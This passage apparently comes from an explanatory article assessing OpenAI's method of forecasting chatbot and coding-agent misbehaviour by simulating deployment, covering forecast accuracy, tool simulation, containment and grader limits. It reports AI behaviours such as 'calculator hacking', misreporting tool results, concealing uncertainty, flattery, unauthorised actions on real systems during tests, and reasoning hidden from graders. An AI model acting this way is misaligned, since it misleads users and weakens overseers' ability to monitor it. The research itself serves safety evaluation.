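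Across the 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates, for example, ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates would not change. The median ratio error was about 1.5 for both.

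The formal comparison used a score that depends on how probable the forecast made the observed count:

score = −[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies in the sample, K is the number that showed the behaviour, and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. On average the simulation scored no better than the previous model's rates, although it scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours.

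The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours, because the same ratio error is penalised more when there are more cases. The simulation would have beaten the previous rates if invented facts were left out of the average, and would have lost by much more if misreporting of tools were left out.

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need a forecast for large changes. But splitting the behaviours this way also favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there.

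### Forecasts made before and after release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They state that nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. They later found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting both made the simulation look worse.

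The table gives the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were really no better:

| Version of the comparison | Against previous rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

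Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so the only forecasts that OpenAI set before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The final result against the difficult prompts is just below the threshold, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for comparing forecasts of rates. To convert test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour using data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

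It was legitimate for the researchers to improve the method before seeing the results, since they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit those results. But the revised forecasts do not show what the method would have predicted when OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-5.4. In its public announcement, OpenAI calls the forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

### An unfaithful environment and changed conversations

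A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation after release. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations that its own users had started. If F is the rate of misbehaviour in that simulation, then

forecast / real rate = (forecast / F) × (F / real rate)

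The forecast and F come from the same model in the same environment, so the first ratio shows the effect of using conversations with the older model. F and the real rate come from the same model and the same population of conversations, so the second ratio shows the effect of the environment. The two effects can offset each other. If using the older conversations raises the estimate by 50% and the environment halves it, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which is closer than the 50% the environment alone would have produced.

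The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5) in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser, so an unrealistic imitation of the browser could easily suppress it.

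They say they have since fixed the difference in software. This is encouraging because improving a simulation is usually easier than predicting what users will ask. However, the study includes no ChatGPT forecasts made after the fix, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A developer could try to correct a forecast for the effect of the test environment before release by using the old model's record. The simulation found 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying the forecast for GPT-5.4 by 56.0/37.6 raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same method makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. An environment can distort two models' behaviour differently, as the hatchery tanks did with modified and ordinary salmon.

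Changes in conversations caused smaller errors, but these changes may matter more for a model that does something new. All four releases were chat models from one series, used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests could explain this, but OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long stretch of the previous model's use, and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

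### New kinds of misbehaviour

Graders count only the behaviours that someone has listed, so the method includes a search for new ones. In the period they studied, Williams and colleagues found one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their automatic search later found it in a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand.

One success in hindsight is limited evidence that the search would find the next new behaviour, especially as calculator hacking was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour, so the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. This assumes that the search finds every new type with at least ten examples in the sample, which they did not test.

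The method cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and a sample with no failures does not rule out failures rarer than that. Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to use difficult prompts and expert attacks to look for rare but severe failures.

It is uncertain whether deployment simulation would have caught GPT-4o's flattery. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably have produced many flattering replies, but somebody would still have had to recognise them as a problem. Sycophancy is not one of the 20 listed behaviours. The closest are encouraging emotional reliance, which the forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated threefold, and reinforcing delusional beliefs. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a harmful pattern that builds up over many exchanges. Simulating several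 replies brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

### Realism and containment when models use tools

Chat replies are easy to test safely because no user receives them during testing. An AI agent that writes software may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times during one task. If testers connect an unreleased agent to live systems, it may leak data or delete files, the kinds of harm they are trying to forecast. If they disconnect it, most of its requests fail and it may behave differently. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that in 2026 models under test took unauthorised actions on real systems, in one case after testers had deliberately given them internet access.

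Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to imitate an agent's tools. When the agent sends a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The method is a compromise between a bare test environment and the real one, like the artificial streams that biologists built as a middle option between a bare tank and a river. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent based on GPT-5.4.

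The imitation was poor until the researchers gave the second model more to work with:

- a record of the original task, including the tools' real responses and any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool responses from other tasks
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

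To measure realism, the researchers showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell the difference would choose the simulation half the time. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it.

The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. The researchers tried to make the test harder by improving both sets of instructions over eight rounds. A different model, or an engineer who knew the code, might still find errors that this judge missed.

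A convincing simulation can also give wrong rates of misbehaviour, for example by leaving out the rare tool failures that provoke it. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself gives more direct evidence. The replays produced misbehaviour at rates similar to those in real use, with differences roughly within the margin of error.

This check was easier than a real forecast because the same model tends to follow a similar path, so the recorded responses still fit. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these responses help less when a new model takes a different approach. Their simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they do not report GPT-5.5's real rates for comparison.

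Containment also weakens as the simulation becomes more realistic. The isolated copy of the code adds little risk, because the agent's changes stay inside it. Read-only access prevents the simulator from altering outside services, but even a request to read a page can send information to whoever runs the server. Testers therefore have to check what those requests contain.

### One developer grading its own models

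OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and it alone holds the conversations. The same grader labels replies before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but can hide an error that affects both sets of labels. For example, if a grader detects only half of all invented facts and counts 100 per 100,000 replies both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is 200.

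OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier releases, but they can detect several of the forms of dishonesty only if the model reveals its intentions in its written reasoning. If future models reason less openly, both the forecast and the measured rate could fall while the behaviour continues.

Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and companies that connect their own software to the models. The forecasts for ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence about misbehaviour in those settings.

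Outsiders could avoid some of these problems by replaying public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to older OpenAI models to people who agreed to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check the results against private data.

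They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. The correlation between the resulting rates and the real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the smaller comparison by Williams and colleagues, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

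Old chats are least useful for predicting behaviour that depends on tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For six agent-related behaviours, such as misreporting tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. Their average error for all forms of misalignment was only 3.6-fold, so a few extreme cases probably dominate the larger figure.

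Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing those doubts in its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The order closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that both tested. But both rankings come from contained tests, and the researchers had no private data from the other companies to show how those models behave in real use. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the order, but the two judges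 could share a bias.

No other developer appears to have published a replication, although OpenAI announced the method only in June 2026. A company with its own users could apply the same five steps to its models. Its results would be more convincing if it gave the forecasts to an outside organisation before release and let that organisation choose the grader and count the cases afterwards.
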